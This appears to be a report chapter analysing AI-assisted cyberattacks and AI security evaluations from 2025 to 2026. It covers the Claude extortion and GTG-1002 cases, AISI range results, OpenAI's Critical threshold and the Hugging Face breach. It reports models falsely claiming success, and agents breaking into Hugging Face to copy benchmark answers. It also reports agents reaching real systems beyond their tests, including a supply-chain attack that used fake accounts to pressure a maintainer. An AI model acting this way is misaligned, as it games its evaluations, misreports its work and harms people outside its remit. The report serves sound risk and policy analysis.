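Without retries, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% makes the whole attack about 21 times as likely to succeed. An agent would go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, though a test of single steps would show only a modest improvement. This is one reason the failures of 2024 were a poor guide to 2025.

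Raising a model's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps in a row it can complete half the time, from 69 to about 139. The evaluation group METR had found that the length of software tasks models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. Sinha and colleagues point out that this growth requires only smaller and smaller gains in the success rate per step.

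As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, the formula simplifies by assuming that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

To test the first assumption, the researchers gave models a very easy task. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers, was told which word to look up next, and had to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model answering without written reasoning had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more errors of its own, and this happened with larger models too.

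Models that reason in writing before they answer did not, and they also completed far more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 more than 2,100. Adding numbers is much simpler than breaking into a network, and the researchers supplied the plan. But the result shows that some failures on long tasks came from mistakes in carrying out the steps, which developers were already reducing, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

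Retries make a long attack far more likely to succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of success, allowing one retry per step raises the chance of completing 32 steps from about 3% to nearly 73%, assuming the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. In a real network, the second attempt may be less likely to work, because a model that has misunderstood the system may repeat its mistake, and a failed login may lock the account or alert the company's technicians.

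The model also has to detect its failures. If it detects only half of them and retries those steps, its success rate per step is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 94.5%, and its chance of completing all 32 steps is only about 16%. An agent that reports success when it has failed therefore loses most of the benefit of retrying.

### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data. Within about a month, this person had targeted at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen data included bank details, patient records, social security numbers and documents about defence technology. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting the victims' files as ransomware gangs do.

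The model worked at every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones. Inside the networks, it collected passwords and helped the criminal gain privileges and reach more machines. It also wrote malicious programs and disguised them. It then extracted the data and sorted it by potential value. To set the ransoms, it analyzed the victims' financial records, and it wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's figures and the regulations the victim might have broken. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally higher.

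The criminal supplied the goal, a set of preferred methods and a false story about authorised security testing. In August, Anthropic stressed that the model had made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. In November, comparing the extortion campaign with a more autonomous case, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" and that the intrusions had started from compromised remote-access systems. Both accounts can be true, since a person can direct an operation and still leave many choices to the model. But their difference in emphasis is a reason to examine who made each decision rather than rely on a general description of autonomy.

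Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. It did not compare the operator's results with what the same person could do without a model, and it reported what the criminal demanded but not whether anyone paid. The case still went well beyond the disclosures of February 2024, because this criminal used the model to operate inside victims' networks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also described a ransomware seller who offered packages to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have built the central parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. Chen and colleagues had concluded in 2021 that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, but Claude had lowered it for at least this seller.

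### GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a larger campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent while banning the accounts involved. The group targeted about 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

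The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They lied to Claude about the purpose of the work. The software tracked progress and combined the results, so the group could work on several targets at once and resume an operation days later.

| Stage | What the model did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Almost nothing | Which organisation to attack |
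| Researching it | Mapped its systems and looked for weaknesses | Whether to go on to an attack |
| Getting in | Wrote and tested an exploit, then used it once approved | Whether to use the exploit |
| Gaining privileges and moving | Collected passwords and found out what each one opened | Whether to use the passwords, especially on sensitive systems |
| Collecting the data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Little |
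| Taking it out | Prepared a summary and proposed what to take | What to take and keep |

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions per target. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the model worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes Klein's examples of short messages that operators typed, including "Yes, continue" and "Are you sure about that?"

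By these figures, human review was much less of a bottleneck than it had been with GPT-3, when somebody had to read every message. If each of the 30 targets had required six ten-minute decisions, one person could have made them all in 30 hours. Graham gave Congress a preliminary estimate that the model, under a single operator, had done the work of a ten-person team.

The 80% to 90% figure, which Anthropic based on the number, speed and pattern of requests, covers only tactical work during the attacks. It excludes building the scaffolding, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and said needed a lot of human labour. A group without good programmers could not have done the same just by opening an account, so Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now potentially attack on this scale depends on whether they can get scaffolding from someone else.

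### False reports of success

Claude often overstated its success. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which took time and made the campaign less effective. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

The chain calculation shows why the obstacle is serious. If a model treats a password as working when it isn't, it does not look for another one, and it plans its next steps around access it does not have. An operator who asks "Are you sure about that?" at the right moment can give the model another chance, but only if they know enough to doubt the right claims.

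Graham also told Congress that the campaign "fundamentally required a human operator" to approve each move to a new phase. This is weaker evidence of a technical limit than the model's false claims, which show that it needed checking. The approvals may only show that its users were cautious. An intelligence service might want a person to approve the use of a stolen password even if the model were perfectly reliable, because a clumsy move could reveal the operation.

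### The dispute over GTG-1002

Security researchers criticised the disclosure within days, mainly because nobody outside Anthropic could check it. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and the fingerprints of their files. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that organisations that find the same traces on their own networks can infer that they were victims too. Anthropic published none, and did not name the tools or the victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "there's nothing in the report" for defenders who need usable intelligence.

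The Stack contrasted this with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which had published indicators for a different group with suspected links to China. Volexity, unlike Anthropic, had to infer from the outside that the group used language models. It was highly confident of this because of the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. This helped those partners, but nobody else could check the account. Public indicators could have confirmed the break-ins, but they would not have settled the argument about the model's autonomy. Toby Lewis, an analyst at the security company Darktrace, told SecureWorld that code behaves the same inside a victim's network whether a person or an AI system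 wrote it. The evidence of how much the model did was in Anthropic's logs and on the attackers' own computers.

Beaumont also objected that the attackers had used ordinary tools that defenders already knew how to detect. Anthropic had itself written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing software, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Lewis described the model as "a smart coordinator for standard offensive tools". The two sides disagreed mainly about whether this mattered. A well-defended company's existing alarms should detect familiar techniques. But an attacker who can use those techniques against many more targets may cause much more damage, and a company that has neglected its defences is not protected by other companies' ability to detect the attack.

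Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure but wrote that it remained unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Attackers automated their scans long before language models existed, so the share of work attributed to the model may include work that older software would have done anyway. There was no comparison with a campaign by the same group against similar targets without Claude. Anthropic also did not give the exact number of successful break-ins, so outsiders could not compare the campaign's success rate with that of ordinary campaigns.

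Others doubted that the model would have cooperated so well. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The attackers' effort partly answers his doubt, since Graham described a well-resourced group that spread its work over many accounts. The basic approach also worked for others. Earlier in 2025, CyberScoop noted, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

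#### Attribution and motives

Anthropic at first gave little reason for blaming China. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the conclusion. Klein and Graham later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour resembled those of earlier Chinese state groups and that its targets matched known Chinese interests. They said the operators also kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped work on a Chinese national holiday. Working hours alone are weak evidence because other countries share the time zone and a careful group could fake them. The holiday and the infrastructure narrow the possibilities. Klein said he could not disclose everything.

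MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the attacker as "a likely China nexus espionage actor". Every technique in the entry cites the same source, so the entry does not independently confirm that attribution.

Some critics asked why Chinese spies would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, thought a private model would have been safer for them and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham thought they used Claude simply because American models were the best available. A group that was confident enough of avoiding detection would need no other reason.

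Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published open-weight models, and Anthropic cited the case to Congress when arguing to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. These interests are a reason to be careful with each company's interpretation, but they are not evidence of whether the attacks happened.

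#### What the correction and later evidence answer

On 14 November, the day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim that the model had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says that it made thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original rate was perhaps a thousand times too high. Even the lower rate is too fast for somebody typing into a chat window, which supports the claim that software was running the attack. But it does not show how many good decisions the model made, because a simple script can also send several requests a second.

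At the December hearing, Royal Hansen of Google said that government-backed attackers had until recently used AI mainly for research, writing and fixing code. During 2025, Google had also found malware in active operations that used a language model to write or disguise its code while running. Hansen called this development "still nascent". It supports the view that 2025 was a turning point, but it provides little evidence about agents that run most of an intrusion, which is a different technique.

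The objection about missing indicators became weaker in 2026. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covered newer cases that the company described as notable examples rather than typical misuse. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that Anthropic had this time included indicators that security teams could use, but still no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

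Better evidence came from attackers' servers, so it did not depend on a model provider's account of its own product. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attackers' scripts, victims' source code and the operators' own logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The attackers had used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to adapt exploits, work out how to get past defences and create phishing pages, and had stolen employee data from a government system in Thailand. By October, as the pattern spread to other groups, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising companies on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers with agent software.

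These finds make the outline of Anthropic's account much more plausible and weaken the suggestion that attackers could not get useful work out of such models. But none of them comes from GTG-1002 itself, so the estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work still rests on Anthropic's own records.

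## 2026: tests of attack capability, and tests that reached real networks

Outsiders could not check how much of the GTG-1002 campaign Claude had carried out by itself, because only Anthropic had the records. In a simulated network, the builders can count every step a model completes and make sure that nobody helps it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests throughout 2026 and soon needed harder ones. That summer, models under test at several organisations also reached real systems that nobody had told them to attack.

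### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is an AISI cyber range in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole corporate network. This takes about 20 hours of expert work. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

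Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Its success rate was lower on the range, as one would expect for a task with a long chain of steps. Without retries, a model would have to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish the range 30% of the time.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. By the same calculation, that requires a 98.4% success rate per step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was no longer the only developer whose model could complete it.

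With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds in 3 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and one that succeeds in 6 could have a rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. These figures alone do not prove that the newer Mythos Preview was better. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment, provides further evidence. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network and never completed the range, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that a developer can change a model's abilities considerably without releasing a new model, so a test made at a model's announcement may soon be out of date.

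AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had gained access. The Brackwell gang is in that position after a clerk has given up a password. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, such as those of a bank with a security team on duty all night.

### The cyber time horizon

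A range gives a model one long task. To follow progress over several years, AISI also uses a large set of shorter puzzles and estimates how long a human expert would take to solve each one. A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds a given share of the time, usually 80% in AISI's work. Task length is measured by the expert's time rather than the model's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would solve four in five puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in AISI's set.

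If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, *d*, at 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models that reason in writing appeared. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes if it doubled every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

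AISI made both estimates by fitting curves to the best models of the time. A few strong new models can change the slope of a curve fitted to few points, so the drop from 8 to 4.7 months does not mean that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February. When AISI left out any single model, the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate results for software tasks implied a similar figure, 4.2 months.

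Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, a horizon would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's puzzles of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted its compute limit.

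AISI could no longer measure how far the horizon extended because the two models failed almost none of its puzzles, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. It could not say whether the models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The human times are another weak point, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the puzzles, relied on estimates for the rest, and had few timings for the six longest. If every estimate were twice the true time, the corrected horizons would all be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the long puzzles' times were overestimated, growth would look faster than it was.

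The limit on computing causes an error in the other direction. AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges, and gave it only simple scaffolding. These restrictions keep old and new models comparable but understate what the new ones can do. The horizon is therefore better evidence of the direction and approximate speed of change than of what a model could do to a particular company.

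### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder network to test the new models, so it spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers worked out likely attacks in advance and followed many standard defensive practices. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

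On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
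| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

These results are much firmer evidence than 3 successes in 10 attempts. A model that succeeds in all 12 attempts very probably has a true success rate of at least 78% on that network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive, because AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

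Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months people spent on the range went into building the network, not breaking into it. Some news coverage compared those five months with the model's five hours. AISI has not published a time for human attackers that would allow a fair comparison.

The low cost may matter more than the speed. A gang that attacked 20 such networks would pay about $3,400 for GPT-6.2 Astra's work at the median price, far less than the ransoms of $75,000 or more that the extortionist of 2025 demanded. The gang would also need scaffolding, a way into the networks and a way to collect the ransom, which the $3,400 does not cover.

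The models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way on its ranges before, and called it "original and experimental security research". Toby Lewis's description of Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign as a coordinator of standard tools does not fit the two Astra models on Zero Energy.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI had already revised its forecasts upwards several times that year. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of the leading models changed the risk calculation for all organisations.

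### How far the Zero Energy result carries

Because AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader help with security work. These measures limit who can use the ability today, but they do not protect against someone who obtains the model without its safeguards. They also do not apply inside OpenAI, where staff run models without safeguards to test them.

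A more serious limit is that nobody was watching for intruders and responding to them, though Zero Energy did have automatic security controls. In a real company, a security team might notice something during a 15-hour attack, lock the stolen account and disconnect the affected machines. AISI says its test cannot show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network.

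Another evaluator, the security company Irregular, did test stealth when it worked with OpenAI to assess GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 52% of the time on short tasks that involved evading defences, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On short tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, the success rate rose from 85% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at intrusion on Zero Energy, but apparently no better at hiding. This is somewhat reassuring for companies with good monitoring, but not for companies whose networks go unwatched at weekends.

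AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result therefore provides little evidence about getting in from the outside, but it remains good evidence about gaining privileges and moving through a network, the stages where attackers once depended on experienced people. A gang that can buy a password or trick an employee does not need the model's help with first entry. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

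Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An intruder has less to search but also fewer ways in and no employees to deceive, so a real network of similar quality could be either easier or harder to attack. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. It has not yet published results for other companies' models on this range.

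### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could do, under rules it calls the Preparedness Framework and first published in December 2023. The top level for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention;
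- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, when somebody gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its then-unreleased model Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

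A company that says it cannot rule out an ability is making a weaker claim than one that says its model has it. There is a good case for acting on the weaker claim, because a developer that waits for proof may discover the ability too late. By November OpenAI had gone further, stating in its documentation for GPT-6.2, according to Thesis9, that both models of that generation, Astra and Sol, meet the threshold.

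#### Zero-days in hardened systems

Irregular's assessment provides the most detailed evidence on the first condition. Its main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, commercially available software and hardware. Irregular does not plant flaws or prescribe an attack route, though some challenges allow a model to use a known flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

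| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty predictions do not closely match how hard the challenges are for models. But the increase between the two models is large at every level except the highest.

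Some of the flaws were previously unknown. GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database system, including its latest release, and wrote an exploit for it. An attacker with network access to such a server could have run commands on it and read its data. If Brackwell kept its 400,000 customer records in that system, the attacker could have skipped most of the work of gaining privileges. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the organisations concerned.

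The model found and exploited a second flaw, in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines damage from a malicious page. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox. A third flaw, in an up-to-date mobile device, was more limited in its effect. It let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

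Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could be a real danger to systems in everyday use if attackers used it. It also wrote that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This counts against the first condition, which requires success in many hardened systems. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploits. A perfect score means that the test has become too easy to measure further progress, and it does not show how the model would do against the best-protected products.

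#### New attacks from start to finish

The case for the second condition is stronger. On Zero Energy, the models received only a general goal, found their own route and completed the attack. AISI says this supports OpenAI's rating for both Astra models. Irregular's results also support the rating. In ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed nine at least once and succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

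Whether this is enough depends on what "hardened" means. Zero Energy had a carefully reviewed design, but it had no defenders and AISI had accidentally left part of it open. If a hardened target must include people who respond to an attack, the condition is unproved. AISI's and Irregular's findings are otherwise compatible. Irregular mostly tested individual products, and an intruder can sometimes take over a network of well-made products through mistakes in how its owner connected them.

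OpenAI requires only one of the two conditions, so its rating seems justified as a basis for precautions. The rating does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into any well-defended company. Irregular's evidence is against that for GPT-6 Astra, and AISI did not test it.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked the models to do this. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went to extreme lengths to copy them instead of solving the tasks.

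An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role. Many copies of the models worked as agents in separate test runs and shared what they found. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work to measure their full ability.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also gained the equivalent of administrator rights over a connected cluster. They obtained passwords and other credentials for Hugging Face's systems, along with a limited amount of internal data.

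The agents downloaded four private code repositories. One GPT-5.6 agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and another read ten protected rows of a dataset used to evaluate models. The agents also used four accounts, on four other companies' services, whose credentials were already exposed on the internet. They used one account to store data and another to relay traffic, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

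The breach was over before OpenAI noticed that its models were responsible:

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
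| 20 | OpenAI connects the two events and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its models' involvement |

OpenAI received the decisive alert eight days after the compromise began and six days after it ended. Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on duty said it could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down and made some repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

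#### What the breach adds to the tests

Unlike the test ranges, Hugging Face was a working company with its own security staff. The agents got in, gained privileges, moved between systems, and collected and removed data. These are the main stages of a data theft, and the agents completed them on a real network, although their target was a set of test answers. OpenAI concluded that abilities seen on AISI's ranges apply in real settings.

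However, Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents before it knew where they came from, partly by using AI agents of its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the intruding agents had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. So much activity leaves many traces, so a criminal who wanted to remain in the network for months would probably have made the agents work more slowly, losing some of their advantage in speed.

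The evidence for this case is better than for GTG-1002, because Hugging Face, the victim, described the intrusion publicly before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. Hugging Face had also replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI found them among the agents' files. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings, but most of the detail about what the models did inside OpenAI still comes from OpenAI itself.

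The incident is weaker evidence about what criminals can do with a model they can buy. The experimental model that did most of the work was never on sale, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it. The agents also had a large amount of computing power, and nobody had to fund each attempt from ransom money. But a model that cannot carry out a difficult attack alone may still do harm as one member of a group. GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit access that other agents had already gained, although it failed every attempt at Zero Energy four months later.

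Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot directly support Astra's rating, although OpenAI describes the systems as "hardened production environments", which might seem to satisfy its own Critical threshold. The agents also used credentials that people had left exposed, as well as previously unknown flaws. Hardening the rest of a network does not help much against an attacker who has working credentials.

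The breach is also hard to fit into the usual calculation of risk. Murray and colleagues begin with the number of threat actors and how often each one attacks. Here no threat actor chose Hugging Face, and the people who ran the test did not want the attack to happen. A company that counts only the groups with a motive to attack it would have missed this risk.

### Other tests that reached real people

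AISI had its own incident the same month. It had given agents internet access during cyber tests, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they used it against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned. That article and *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) both reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were involved.

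AISI (2026) later examined the most severe case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts a piece of software to expose everyone who installs it. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. AISI found that the incident caused no real-world harm, but a successful attack could have reached users far beyond the original target.

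AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its work, with tighter control of internet access and monitoring during tests. The Astra models had no internet access when AISI tested them on Zero Energy.

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so most of these incidents are stronger evidence that models will overstep a test's limits than that they can defeat good defences. The Hugging Face breach, in which the models also found previously unknown flaws, was evidence of both.

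AISI then tested whether a newer model would behave the same way. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the outside world, so nothing the model did could reach anybody. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation and switched off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks. The model attacked targets outside the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, including by inventing identities to deceive software developers. AISI could measure how often the model attempted such attacks, but not how often they would have worked, because the developers were simulated too.

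## 2026: what attackers have done with models

Tests on simulated networks measure what models can do, but not how criminals and spies use the models they can get. Anthropic can observe some of this use on its own service. In June 2026 it published a statistical study of hundreds of banned accounts, and in September it described a smaller number of serious operations in detail.

### The 832 banned accounts

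*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, and the researchers picked the ones they knew enough about to classify. They matched a summary of each account's activity against MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

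Most users wanted help with writing malicious programs and hiding them:

| What the user sought | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any help with evading defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

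Only 54 users sought help with lateral movement. Lateral movement, gaining privileges, exfiltration and damage to victims' systems together made up 8.7% of all observations. The typical user was therefore more like the attackers of 2024, who asked a chatbot for scripts, than like GTG-1002, which had Claude do most of an intrusion. This was true even though 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself.

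An observation means that somebody had Claude help with a technique or carry it out. The resulting program may never have reached a victim, so the 560 accounts that developed malware can't be counted as 560 attacks. The figure for lateral movement may also be low partly because Anthropic can't see what attackers do without Claude. A criminal might write malware with Claude and then move through the network by hand, or with an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

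### How the risk score works

The researchers gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

"Threat" covers how clear the user's malicious intent was, how skilled they seemed and what they did to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" here means how much the model could contribute to the harm, although the word usually refers to a weakness in the victim's systems. Tools that can act automatically get more points. "Impact" covers the actual or potential consequences.

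Security specialists traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues added the factors instead, to find users who deserved attention even when one factor was missing or unclear, such as a criminal who had built working malware but had no known victim.

Suppose, with invented scores, that such a criminal gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 60. A second criminal steals Brackwell's database with a bought password, has Claude translate the extortion letter, and gets 15, 5 and 25 points, for a total of 45. The first criminal scores higher even though only the second has stolen anything. That ranking makes sense for a provider deciding which accounts to investigate. But the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as the researchers acknowledge,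 and none of its three parts measures how well the target is defended.

The 54 users who sought help with lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The researchers call seeking this help the strongest marker of a high-risk user. The scoring method may explain part of the link, since they also write that it gives such activities the highest weight.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

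The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

Almost all the accounts above the line were rated medium. Anthropic had shared an earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts over 11 months, for Verizon's annual report on data breaches, the *2026 DBIR*. Fewer than 1% of those accounts, or at most seven, were rated high or critical. The change during the year was therefore mainly from low to medium.

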